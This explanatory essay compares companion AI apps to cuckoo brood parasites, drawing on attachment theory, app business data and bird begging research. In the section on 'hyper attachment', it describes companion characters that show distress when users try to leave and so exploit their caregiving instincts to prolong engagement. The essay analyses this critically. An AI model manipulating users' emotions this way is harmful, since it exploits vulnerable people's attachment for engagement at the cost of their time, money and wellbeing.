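# Companion AI, evolved attachment signals and the limits of human defenses

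## Brood parasites, human attachment and companion apps

Brood parasites are animals that leave their young to be raised by other parents, of the same or another species. The best known is the common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*), whose chicks grow up in the nests of small songbirds. The bird that raises the chick, called the host, feeds it because the egg and the chick provide cues that the host's parental behavior evolved to respond to.

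Companion apps offer an AI character for a continuing emotional relationship with the user. The characters express affection, refer back to earlier conversations and sometimes appear lonely or hurt, and people evolved to respond to such cues in one another. This raises the question of whether the apps obtain human attention and care in roughly the way a cuckoo chick obtains food from its host, and whether people have defenses comparable to those of host birds. The comparison is an analogy, not an established theory, though research supports several of its parts.

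### The common cuckoo, from egg to fledgling

In *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014) define brood parasitism as a breeding strategy in which a parasite manipulates a host into raising its offspring. About 1% of bird species depend on it entirely, a dependence that has evolved seven separate times in birds. Some fishes and arthropods also practice it.

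A female common cuckoo lays around eight eggs in a season. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how she lays each one in another bird's nest. She visits in the late afternoon, on a day when the host is still laying its own clutch. The reed warbler, one of her regular hosts, lays at dawn and is more likely to be away from the nest by the afternoon. The cuckoo removes one host egg, lays her own in its place and leaves, all in less than ten seconds. Her egg needs one day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the host's eggs and any hatched chicks out of the nest.

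The hosts now feed only the cuckoo chick. They bring it food for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves. In that time, the cuckoo grows to six times the weight of its hosts. None of the hosts' own young from that nest survive.

Losses on this scale favor hosts that can avoid them, and they have set off what biologists call an arms race, in which each host defense selects for a counter-adaptation in the parasite, which in turn selects for new defenses. One result is mimicry, a resemblance that evolved because it causes another animal to mistake one thing for another. Female cuckoos belong to strains that each favor a particular host species, and most strains in Europe lay eggs that match their host's reasonably well. Davies singles out one exception, the strain that parasitizes dunnocks. Its eggs are pale brown and spotted and look nothing like the dunnock's plain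 turquoise eggs, but dunnocks do not reject foreign eggs. Close matches occur where hosts do reject foreign eggs, which is strong evidence that this rejection caused the mimicry to evolve. Adult cuckoos also mimic hawks, and Feeney and colleagues report that this appears to reduce mobbing, the noisy attacks that hosts make on a parasite near the nest.

The common cuckoo chick has a brighter, redder mouth than the host's own nestlings and soon dwarfs its foster parents, yet even host species that throw out odd-looking eggs never reject the chick. A parasite can therefore get care without passing for the host's own young, provided it gives the right signal. This possibility matters for companion apps because a person can know that a chatbot is a chatbot and still respond to it.

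### Two systems for seeking and giving care

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth was among those who extended it to bonds later in life. The theory's central idea is that stress or discomfort activates an innate motivational system, which leads a person to seek out an attachment figure, meaning someone they perceive as reliable or protective.

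*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four established markers of such a bond. Proximity seeking is a lasting wish to stay physically or psychologically close to the attachment figure. Separation distress is the sadness, grief or longing that follows when the figure is absent or lost. The figure is a safe haven if the person turns to it for comfort when upset, and a secure base if the person is confident enough in its support to explore and act independently. A toddler at a playground can show all four within ten minutes by keeping a parent in sight, crying when the parent steps away, running back after a fall, and then setting off again for the slide.

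An attachment figure does not have to return the feeling. People form one-sided, or parasocial, bonds with celebrities, and some become attached to objects. They are more likely to do so when the people close to them fail to provide security.

Caregiving is a separate system from attachment. It motivates a person to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A child's distress activates both systems, attachment in the child and caregiving in the parent. Adults have both and switch between them, so a person may comfort their partner one day and need comforting the next.

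A cuckoo chick receives parental care from its host, but the host seeks no comfort from the chick. A companion app can engage a user's tendencies both to give care and to seek comfort. When a lonely user turns to the app for reassurance, the user is in the position of the young animal and the app is in the position of the parent. The user resembles a host only when the character itself seems to need something.

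### What companion apps are and how they earn money

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companion chatbots from general assistants by their purpose. People open an assistant such as ChatGPT to get a task done, and the session can end with the answer. A companion keeps the same character across conversations, and the product offers a relationship with that character. Romance is a large part of the market. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* cites data from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that 17% of active companion apps had "girlfriend" in their name, compared with 4% that had "boyfriend" or "fantasy".

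The companies sell subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. De Freitas argues that because consumer companion apps typically make money from engagement, they have an incentive to adopt features that keep people talking. The trade site DatingNews reports that, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower, a companion app offers a relationship that need not end, whereas a dating app loses its customer after a successful match.

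Holding people's attention does not guarantee a profit, however. Character.AI, one of the best-known companies in the field, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. The company added in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

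Lawsuits added to Character.ai's trouble, including several from families who said their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company told the court that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer and wind it down if no suitable bid came.

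Based on these accounts, a companion app does not always earn more when a user stays longer. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, and under a flat subscription someone who chats for five hours a day pays the same as someone who chats for ten minutes. Advertising and in-app purchases tie income more closely to time spent, so the incentive that De Freitas describes is probably strongest in apps that rely on them.

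### How many people use them

User counts vary widely depending on what is counted. De Freitas gives over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. In *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, Rijo (2026) reports 163 million users for Character.AI, based on its bankruptcy papers. That figure presumably includes many people who tried the service and stopped.

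Dedicated companion apps have far fewer users than general assistants. A Chinese market analysis, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), put the companion app Talkie at more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026 and ChatGPT at about a billion. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), ChatGPT's mobile app had already reached that level in May. Assistant use has also grown faster. EMARKETER reports that in 2025 Americans spent 40% more time in companion apps and 411% more in assistant apps.

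Companion apps do take up a lot of hours for their size. Americans spent about 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025, and DatingNews gives 705 million as the comparable figure for 2026, an increase of roughly a fifth. (The site also says that worldwide time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but Sensor Tower's own release gives that growth for generative AI apps as a whole.)

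Surveys show that much emotional use of AI takes place outside dedicated companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% used AI built specifically for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT.

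Estimates of companion app use among young people depend heavily on the question asked. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 US teenagers, which De Freitas cites, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. In Sensor Tower's research, 12% of 18-to-24-year-olds had used a companion app in the previous three months, and a third of those users were looking for companionship, according to DatingNews. Some of the gap must come from asking about any past use rather than recent use, and some may come from how respondents understood "companion".

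That boundary is becoming harder to draw. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added companion characters to the app for its general assistant, Grok (*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, 2025).

### "Hyper attachment" and the comparison with cuckoos

De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, has made the fullest case that people's bonds with these products are attachments in Bowlby's sense. He finds signs of all four markers of attachment among users, though he considers the evidence for the secure base the most tentative. He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they draw especially strong attachment behavior because they combine features that other attachment targets have only in part.

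He bases his argument on a comparison of five kinds of target across seven features. Objects have only one of the features, availability on demand, and celebrities have only the appearance of an inner life. Pets respond to their owners, are available, seem sentient, do not judge and elicit care, but they lack empathy and do not validate what a person feels. Other people empathize and validate feelings, but they are not always available and they do judge. Only AI companions have all seven features. This is De Freitas's own classification of typical cases, not a set of measurements, and "sentient" and "empathetic" refer only to how the target appears to the person.

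Some survey evidence bears on the classification. De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users how close they felt to various people and products, and the users ranked their AI companion above every human relationship except a family member. ChatGPT users, asked a similar question, ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, but less than the loss of a pet. These answers come from regular users of the app, so they cannot show how a typical person would respond, but they do support treating dedicated companions separately from assistants. The result for pets is hard to reconcile with the word "hyper" if it means a stronger pull than any living creature exerts.

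De Freitas's other proposal is a closer parallel to the cuckoo. He argues that companion apps also capture the caregiving system when a character shows distress, for instance as the user tries to leave. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need.

Other writers have drawn similar conclusions from the study of animal behavior. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli* that junk food, pornography and television exploit human instincts with exaggerated versions of natural cues. In *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra (2025) extends her argument to AI companions, whose patience and attentiveness exceed what any friend could sustain. He argues by analogy and offers no measurements. Neither he nor De Freitas discusses brood parasites, but their proposals can be matched to the biology of cuckoos as follows.

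| | Common cuckoo | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | An egg like the host's own; the chick's begging | Warmth, apparent empathy, expressions of need |
| Receiver | Host parents | The user's attachment and caregiving systems |
| Exploiter | The cuckoo, which gains surviving young | The company, which gains time and revenue |
| Cost | The host's brood and about five weeks of feeding | Possibly time, money and human contact; researchers disagree |
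| Defense | Mobbing, egg rejection | Recognizing the appeal, limiting use, leaving |

In the table, "exploiter" means a party that gains from another's response at the other's expense, whether or not it intends to. A cuckoo chick that is a few hours old and still blind ejects the host's eggs because chicks that did so left more descendants, not because it plans to deceive anyone. A company's staff may set out to lengthen conversations, but they may also get the same result without aiming for it, by keeping whichever version of a character people come back to. The character itself needs no motives and, unlike the cuckoo chick, does not gain from the signals it gives.

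The entry for cost is the least certain. A host gets nothing in return for raising a cuckoo, but many users say that a companion app comforts them. A user who gains more than they give up has not been exploited in this sense, however strong the attachment.

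## Why exaggerated signals can draw stronger responses than natural ones

Biologists call an exaggerated signal a supernormal stimulus when it draws a stronger response than the natural signal it resembles. If companion apps work this way, their warmth or apparent need could attract people more strongly than a friend's would. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) lists examples from birds, fish, frogs and insects. Female widowbirds, for instance, prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened. Some of the earliest and best-known experiments used gulls, but parts of that evidence are weaker than their fame suggests.

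### Gull chicks and the red rod

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen held that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) gives the example of robins defending a territory, which attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was still brown. Such an animal is easy to fool, because an imitation has to copy only the features that trigger the response.

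Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot near the tip of the parent's yellow bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how much the chicks pecked. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective object looked nothing like a gull. Ross-Smith describes it as a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

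In the original data from Tinbergen's related work on the color of the spot, chicks pecked more at a black spot than a red one, although textbooks cite the work as proof that they prefer red. Tinbergen attributed the result to his mistake of showing the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he later adjusted his figures to allow for that. Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, reproduces the abstract of an essay in which ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's accounts of the experiment departed from his data over the years.

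ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both ways. When they showed the red-spotted model more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had done, the chicks lost interest in it and red did not come first. When they showed all the models equally often, it did. Tinbergen had guessed correctly about an experiment that he described but never carried out. The replication concerns the natural color of the spot, however, and leaves open whether an exaggerated bill does better than a real one.

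Ross-Smith tested that with chicks of a close relative, the lesser black-backed gull, on the Welsh island of Flat Holm. She hatched 31 of them in an incubator, so they had never seen an adult, and showed each one a flat card model of a gull's head and a red rod 3 mm thick. In 30 seconds the rod drew 21.7 pecks on average and the head 17.1. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod works because a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill as a thin red streak, but a third model, which showed the head from below, drew only 16.2 pecks.

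In a second experiment, with 22 chicks, Ross-Smith added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. Adding three white stripes raised this to 17.1, while making the bill longer or thinner had little effect. The stripes were the most powerful feature, although no large white-headed gull has them on its bill. When she varied the rod's thickness, pecks rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm.

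The rod did not clearly do better in another series, where it drew 22.0 pecks and the plain head 20.1, a difference small enough to be chance. The same kind of head had drawn only half as many pecks in the earlier series. Ross-Smith suspects that the other models in the later series, most of which had three of the rod's features, made the chicks peck more overall. If so, the size of a supernormal effect can depend on what else the animal has just seen.

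Chicks may not even treat the rod as a bill. In their first week they eat many worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish and ringed like the rod. Ross-Smith cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller, in which chicks made peeping calls at model heads but pecked at rods in near silence. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food, and Ross-Smith's own feeding tests gave this idea some support. If they are right, this well-known example of a supernormal stimulus draws pecks because it resembles a worm, not because it exaggerates a parent's bill.

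### Eggs that gulls prefer to their own

Experiments on eggs avoid this problem, because the gull does the same thing with the model as with the real egg. Tinbergen's former student Gerard Baerends and his colleague Rudolf Drent led this work at the University of Groningen. *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (Ruwet, 1999) reports that the group spent twelve breeding seasons on it between 1951 and 1974. They offered nesting herring gulls two model eggs at a time and recorded which one the bird retrieved. Baerends painted about two hundred dummies and also made glass, square and giant eggs, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*.

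Davies reports that Baerends and Drent could make a model egg more attractive to gulls than a real one by making it slightly larger and more finely speckled. The gulls also retrieved green models more readily than brown ones, although brown is closer to the usual background color of their eggs. The University of Groningen's account agrees with Davies's only on size, describing the birds as caring about shape and size and hardly at all about dots or color.

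Davies notes that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs. He takes this as a hint that an arms race need not end in perfect mimicry, since a slightly exaggerated egg might serve the cuckoo better than an exact copy. But a cuckoo is much bigger than a reed warbler, which could explain the size of its eggs even if warblers don't prefer larger ones.

### Preferences that selection never penalized

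The psychologist John Staddon proposed an explanation for why a bird would prefer a model to its own egg in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975). Natural selection can shape an animal's response only to things its ancestors met, and it often pushes that response in only one direction.

A gull that incubates undersized objects, for example, may waste weeks on a pebble or a failed egg, so selection favors a weaker response to small ones. If gulls never encounter oversized eggs, there is no selection against preferring them. The rule "the bigger, the better" then works just as well as an accurate sense of how big an egg should be, and it may be simpler for a nervous system to follow. The preference becomes visible only when an experimenter puts a giant egg beside the nest.

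A parasite can also expose the preference by laying oversized eggs. When birds that favor those eggs lose their broods, selection can begin to act against the preference. If this account is right, animals should be most vulnerable to exaggerated signals that are new to their species. Companion apps would qualify, since no earlier generation of people met anything like them.

### Peak shift

An animal can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli, through an effect called peak shift. It appears when an animal learns to respond to one stimulus and ignore a similar one. The commentary *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference* discusses the example of a rat that is rewarded for responding to a rectangle but not for responding to another shape. The rat later responds even more strongly to a longer rectangle it has never seen, so its strongest response has shifted away from the unrewarded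 shape.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *x* measure the feature in question, with the rewarded stimulus at *x* = 0 and the unrewarded one at *x* = −1. Training creates a tendency to respond (excitation), which is strongest at 0 and spreads to similar values. It also creates a weaker tendency to hold back (inhibition), which is strongest at −1 and spreads in the same way. The animal's response is the difference between the two:

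*R*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

At the rewarded value, *x* = 0, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.30, so the response is 0.70. A small step to the right reduces excitation only slightly, because that curve is nearly flat at its top, but inhibition is already falling steeply. The response peaks at 0.74 when *x* = 0.29, where excitation is 0.96 and inhibition is 0.22.

The gain is only about 6%. The response falls back to 0.70 by *x* = 0.6 and drops to 0.13 at *x* = 2, because by then the stimulus no longer resembles the rewarded one. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005) describe the preference as "directional, but limited" in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*.

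Learning of this kind cannot explain why Ross-Smith's incubator chicks preferred the rod, since they had never seen a bill. But the same arithmetic could describe an evolved preference if selection against responding to small eggs replaces the missing reward. Ross-Smith suggests treating the two effects as parts of a continuum, with learning playing a larger role in peak shift. The main practical difference is that peak shift has a built-in limit on how far the preference extends, while selection that pushes from only one side does not. The animal's senses may still set a limit, as the fall in pecking at thick rods suggests.

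Both effects could occur in people. Someone who has learned to avoid cold or critical company might, because of peak shift, prefer a companion somewhat warmer than any friend they have had. The peak-shift model also predicts that they would find extreme warmth unappealing, though this is not an empirical finding.

### Human responses to infants and pets

Parents in many species respond to particular features of their young. American coot chicks have bright orange feathers, and when researchers trimmed these from some chicks, the parents preferred to feed the untrimmed chicks, which grew faster and survived better.

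The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that people respond to infants in a similar way. He used the term *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, for a set of features that includes a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks. He argued that these features look cute to adults and prompt them to give care.

Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the proposal in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults* (2009). They altered photographs of real infants to strengthen or weaken these features, for instance by making the face rounder and the forehead higher, or the face narrower and the forehead lower. The 122 students who rated the pictures found the faces with strengthened features cuter than the unaltered ones and felt more motivated to look after those infants. The faces with weakened features scored lowest. In a brain-imaging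 study the same year, Glocker's group showed such faces to 16 women who had never had children. Stronger baby schema went with more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

These experiments are well controlled, but they do not show a supernormal response. Glocker and colleagues kept the altered features within the range found in ordinary infants so that the faces would look normal. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports a similar result, with chicks pecking more at a larger red spot of a size that real parents have. In both cases a strong natural signal drew more response than a weak one. Glocker and colleagues did not test whether an infant with impossibly large eyes would attract still more care.

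People also respond to these cues when they come from another species, as they do with pets. In *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer argued that pets manipulate responses that evolved mainly for the bond between parent and child. Owners are first attracted by the animal's infant-like looks, and they stay attached partly because they credit it with thoughts and feelings. Archer thought that some people get more satisfaction from a pet than from other people because the pet seems to offer an unconditional relationship. De Freitas makes a similar argument about AI companions.

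Cats provide the best evidence that a specific cue can strengthen a human response. In *The Cry Embedded Within the Purr* (2009), Karen McComb and colleagues compared the purrs cats make when they want food with their other purrs. Even listeners who had never owned a cat judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant at the same volume. Those purrs contain a high-pitched component, similar in frequency to a human infant's cry, within the usual low rumble. When the researchers removed only that component, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

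The purr has this effect even though the owner knows the cat is not a baby, which makes it a closer parallel to a companion app than the gull's egg is. But McComb and colleagues compared purrs with other purrs and did not test whether a purr moves people more than a baby's cry does, so their study does not show that the purr exaggerates the human care cue it borrows.

### When a stimulus counts as supernormal

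Popular writers use the term much more loosely than these experiments justify. *Supernormal Stimuli* (Barrett, 2010) applies it to things people make "from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". A blog post, *The age of superstimuli* (2018), defines a superstimulus roughly as any sensory input with a large effect on thought or behavior, "usually" because it amplifies something that people evolved to respond to. Almost anything popular fits a definition that broad, so calling a product supernormal would only mean that people like it a lot.

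Under a stricter use of the term, a study has to identify the natural signal and the response it normally draws, then change a measurable feature of that signal beyond its natural range. The altered signal must draw more of the same response than the natural one does. In the gull experiments, a count of pecks alone could mislead because the silent chicks may have been feeding instead of begging. Tinbergen also showed chicks the red-spotted models more often than the others, and such uneven exposure can hide a preference.

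An altered signal can draw a stronger response because it is new rather than because it is exaggerated. When Ross-Smith changed how much ultraviolet light the red spot reflected, chicks on average pecked more at the altered heads whether she had raised or lowered the reflectance. They may have been responding to anything unusual. The effect appeared on only one of the two test days.

A signal that draws a stronger response than the usual natural one is not necessarily exaggerated. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, chicks pecked more at a black-tipped bill, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red bill that adults have in the breeding season.

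| Stimulus | Natural signal | Beyond the natural range? | Stronger response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rod with white rings | Parent's bill | Yes | Usually, but chicks may take it for food |
| Larger, more finely speckled model egg | Gull's own egg | Yes, compared with the bird's own eggs | Yes |
| Infant face with strengthened baby schema | The same face, unaltered | No | Yes |
| Cat's food-seeking purr | Infant's cry | Not shown | Not compared with a cry |
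| AI companion | Attentive friend or partner | Plausibly, in patience and availability | Suggested by surveys of users |

Junk food is the standard human example of an exaggerated signal drawing a stronger response, but it is a weaker example than it seems. People may overeat sugary food because of how the body regulates appetite, rather than because they prefer food sweeter than any found in nature.

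*Irresistible by Design* notes that an AI companion, unlike a painted egg, can adjust to each user during a conversation, so it could move toward whatever that person responds to most. Such a system might become very attractive without exaggerating anything, by finding a level of warmth within the normal human range that suits the user. Distinguishing the effect of exaggeration from that of tailoring would require an experiment that varies one quality, such as warmth, in steps from below what people get from a good friend to well above it. Kirk and colleagues varied an AI's warmth in steps and found that its appeal rose and then fell, but they compared versions of the AI only with one another, so their results do not show where a good friend would fall on the scale.

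## How cuckoo chicks get hosts to feed them

A young cuckoo pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, which removes its competitors for food but also most of the begging that makes the parents bring food. It needs as much food as a whole brood and has to beg for it alone. Cowbirds, a group of brood parasites in the Americas, avoid this problem by leaving the host's chicks alive. In *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar, 2017), the biologist Rebecca Kilner recalls field experiments in which the host's chicks helped a young cowbird attract more food. She adds that a common cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it had to share.

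### What a parent bird responds to

Nestlings beg by calling and by opening their mouths wide, which exposes a brightly colored gape. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers adjust how much food they bring based on both the area of open mouths they see and the rate of calling they hear. Together, the two signals reflect the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. Fast calling, for instance, could come from four slightly hungry chicks or two very hungry ones, and the parents can distinguish these cases by looking at the mouths.

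A simplified rule shows what this means for a cuckoo. Let *G* be the gape area and *C* the calling rate, both scaled so that a typical brood of four scores 1, and suppose that the parents give them equal weight in setting the amount of food, *F*:

*F* = ½*G* + ½*C*

The brood gets *F* = 1. A lone chick with half the brood's gape area would have to call at 1.5 times the brood's rate to get the same amount. The weights and the gape area are only examples, but under any rule in which one signal can make up for the other, a chick that shows less gape than a brood has to call faster than the brood to be fed as much.

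### One chick that calls like a brood

Davies, Kilner and David Noble first tested whether size alone explained how much food a cuckoo chick gets. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo, and the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo. These chicks also called much more slowly than a cuckoo, about once a second compared with 5.6 times a second. A whole brood of reed warblers called 3.6 times a second, and a lone reed warbler chick called about once every three seconds.

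The researchers then put a loudspeaker by the nest and played cuckoo calls alongside the blackbird or thrush chick. The warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the parents were not just reacting to a loudspeaker, the researchers also played calls beside ordinary warbler broods. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding, while those of a single warbler chick did not.

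Kilner and two colleagues concluded in 1998 that the cuckoo's call mimics a brood, but a year later they argued that the cuckoo exploits the way warblers already respond to begging, rather than copying a brood's signals. The chick shows less gape than a brood and makes up for this with exaggerated calling. Its measured rate of 5.6 calls a second, about 1.6 times the brood's, fits that account.

*How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* tested other explanations for the rapid calls. The calls varied with the chick's hunger and served only to get food, so they are not a way to prevent rejection by the host. They also do not reflect a need for more food than a brood requires, because the cuckoo grew about as fast as four reed warblers together and more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size.

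Reed warblers can work harder than this, at least for a while, as they do when researchers add chicks to their nests. A cuckoo has no genetic stake in its hosts' future, but Davies suggests that it still gains nothing by pushing them that far if it then depends on a feeding rate they cannot sustain. A warbler chick has a different reason not to call like a cuckoo. It would use its own energy to make the calls but share the extra food with its siblings.

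Most of these experiments measured how often parents brought food, which only roughly indicates how much the chick ate. Van Oosten (2023), in *Food Provisioning and Body Mass of Nestling Meadow Pipits and Cuckoos*, found that meadow pipits made fewer visits to a cuckoo than to their own brood, yet the cuckoo left the nest heavier than the whole pipit brood. The pipits may have brought it larger prey, or it may have needed less energy to keep warm.

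### False mouths on the wings

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which breeds in Japan and elsewhere in East Asia, also grows up alone after evicting the host's young. Its chick displays what look like extra mouths instead of making extra calls. It has a patch of bare yellow skin at the bend of each wing, close in color to its gape, and it raises and shakes a wing almost every time a parent arrives with food. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) reports that host parents tried to put food onto the patch.

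Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, argued that the display makes one chick look like several. When they painted the patches black, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. This shows that the patches bring in food, and the misplaced feeds suggest that they work because parents mistake them for mouths. The resemblance is not especially close to a human eye, but hosts may miss the difference because their nests are dark. Ueda's *Evolution of host manipulation by host-specific parasitic bird* suggests that the light in host nests helps explain why different cuckoos use different tactics.

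### Mimicry, imitation of a brood and exaggeration

Tanaka and Ueda (2005) complain in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds* that biologists use inconsistent terms for these signals. Three processes are easy to confuse because each can end with a parent feeding a parasite.

The first method is to mimic the host's young. African indigobird and whydah chicks grow up beside the chicks of their finch hosts and closely resemble them. *Mimicry and manipulation*, in The Conversation, reports that researchers modeled what the parent birds see and found that the parasites match the color and pattern of the host chicks' mouths. The parasites also copy the host chicks' calls and begging movements.

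A parasite can instead imitate a larger brood, as the hawk-cuckoo does. It doesn't have to look much like a host chick, as long as the parents respond as if they had more mouths to feed.

A parasite can also exaggerate a signal beyond its natural range, so that parents respond more strongly even if they make no mistake about the number of chicks. Experiments found no evidence that the common cuckoo's bright red mouth is such a supernormal stimulus, though people had long assumed it was. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. Parents of all three species gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the other chicks in the same nest. Reddening the mouths of whole reed warbler broods made no difference either.

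This is good evidence that redness does not explain the cuckoo's success with these hosts, although birds, unlike people, see ultraviolet light. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) objected that earlier tests of mouth color had ignored bird vision. They calculated that the hawk-cuckoo's gape, and especially its wing patch, would be more visible to hosts than their own chicks' mouths, partly because the gape and patch reflect more ultraviolet. The wing patch might therefore both imitate a mouth and exaggerate its color, but they had not tested whether hosts respond to the exaggeration.

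The common cuckoo's call is also hard to classify. Parents might take rapid calling as a sign of more chicks or of greater hunger. They would bring more food in either case, so the loudspeaker experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Blair (2024), in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides*, notes that nobody had specifically tested which is right.

Honeyguides are African parasites that kill the host's chicks soon after hatching. Davies suggested that vocal imitation of broods might be widespread, citing a report that a honeyguide chick sounds like several young. But when Blair compared recordings of two honeyguide species with those of their hosts, the parasites' calls resembled those of a single host chick, not a brood. Hosts still bring a honeyguide chick as much food as they would a whole brood, and how it gets that much is unclear.

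The common cuckoo is a better model than the whydah for companion apps, whose users know they are talking to software. The cuckoo chick makes up for a weak signal with a strong one. An app might similarly make up for the lack of a face or touch by always replying at once, but this is conjecture.

### Chicks that adjust their calls to the host

A parasite that uses several host species may need a different signal for each. Common cuckoo chicks solve part of this problem by changing how fast they call. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared cuckoo chicks from the nests of four host species and found that their calling rate differed with the host. The structure of their notes did not differ with the host, although the hosts' own chicks had notes that differed in structure between species.

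Chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, change their calls to suit the host. For *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races* (2008), Langmore, Maurer and colleagues moved cuckoo eggs from the nests of the species' main host, the superb fairy-wren, to those of a secondary host, the buff-rumped thornbill. The chicks at first called like fairy-wrens, but their calls then became more variable and soon resembled those of thornbill chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that both the pitch range and the length of the calls changed.

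The cuckoos had no thornbill chicks to copy, because they evict the host's young soon after hatching. Langmore and colleagues concluded that the host parents shaped the calls. Blair explains that a chick tries several calls and favors the ones that bring food. Learning also allows chicks of both sexes to develop a suitable call. A female cuckoo can pass an egg pattern suited to one host to her daughters, probably on a chromosome that only females carry, but her sons also have to beg and would not inherit a call passed on this way.

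Cuckoo chicks do not always adjust their calls to match their host's. *Host-Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* cites an earlier finding that young bronze-cuckoos fail to match the calls of another secondary host, the scarlet robin. Levaillant's cuckoos sounded like their main host, the brown babbler, but likewise mostly did not match a secondary host. Either the chicks cannot change their calls enough, or they don't need to because these hosts feed them anyway.

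The bronze-cuckoo is the closest parallel in this research to an AI companion that adapts to its user. The chick needs only a varied set of calls and a response from the host parents, and doesn't need to know what a thornbill sounds like.

### When cuckoo calls reduce feeding

Some begging signals work on many kinds of birds. In an experiment that Blair describes, great tits, which have no history with cowbirds, responded more strongly to recordings of shiny cowbird chicks than to their own young. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of the feeds that researchers saw the fledglings receive.

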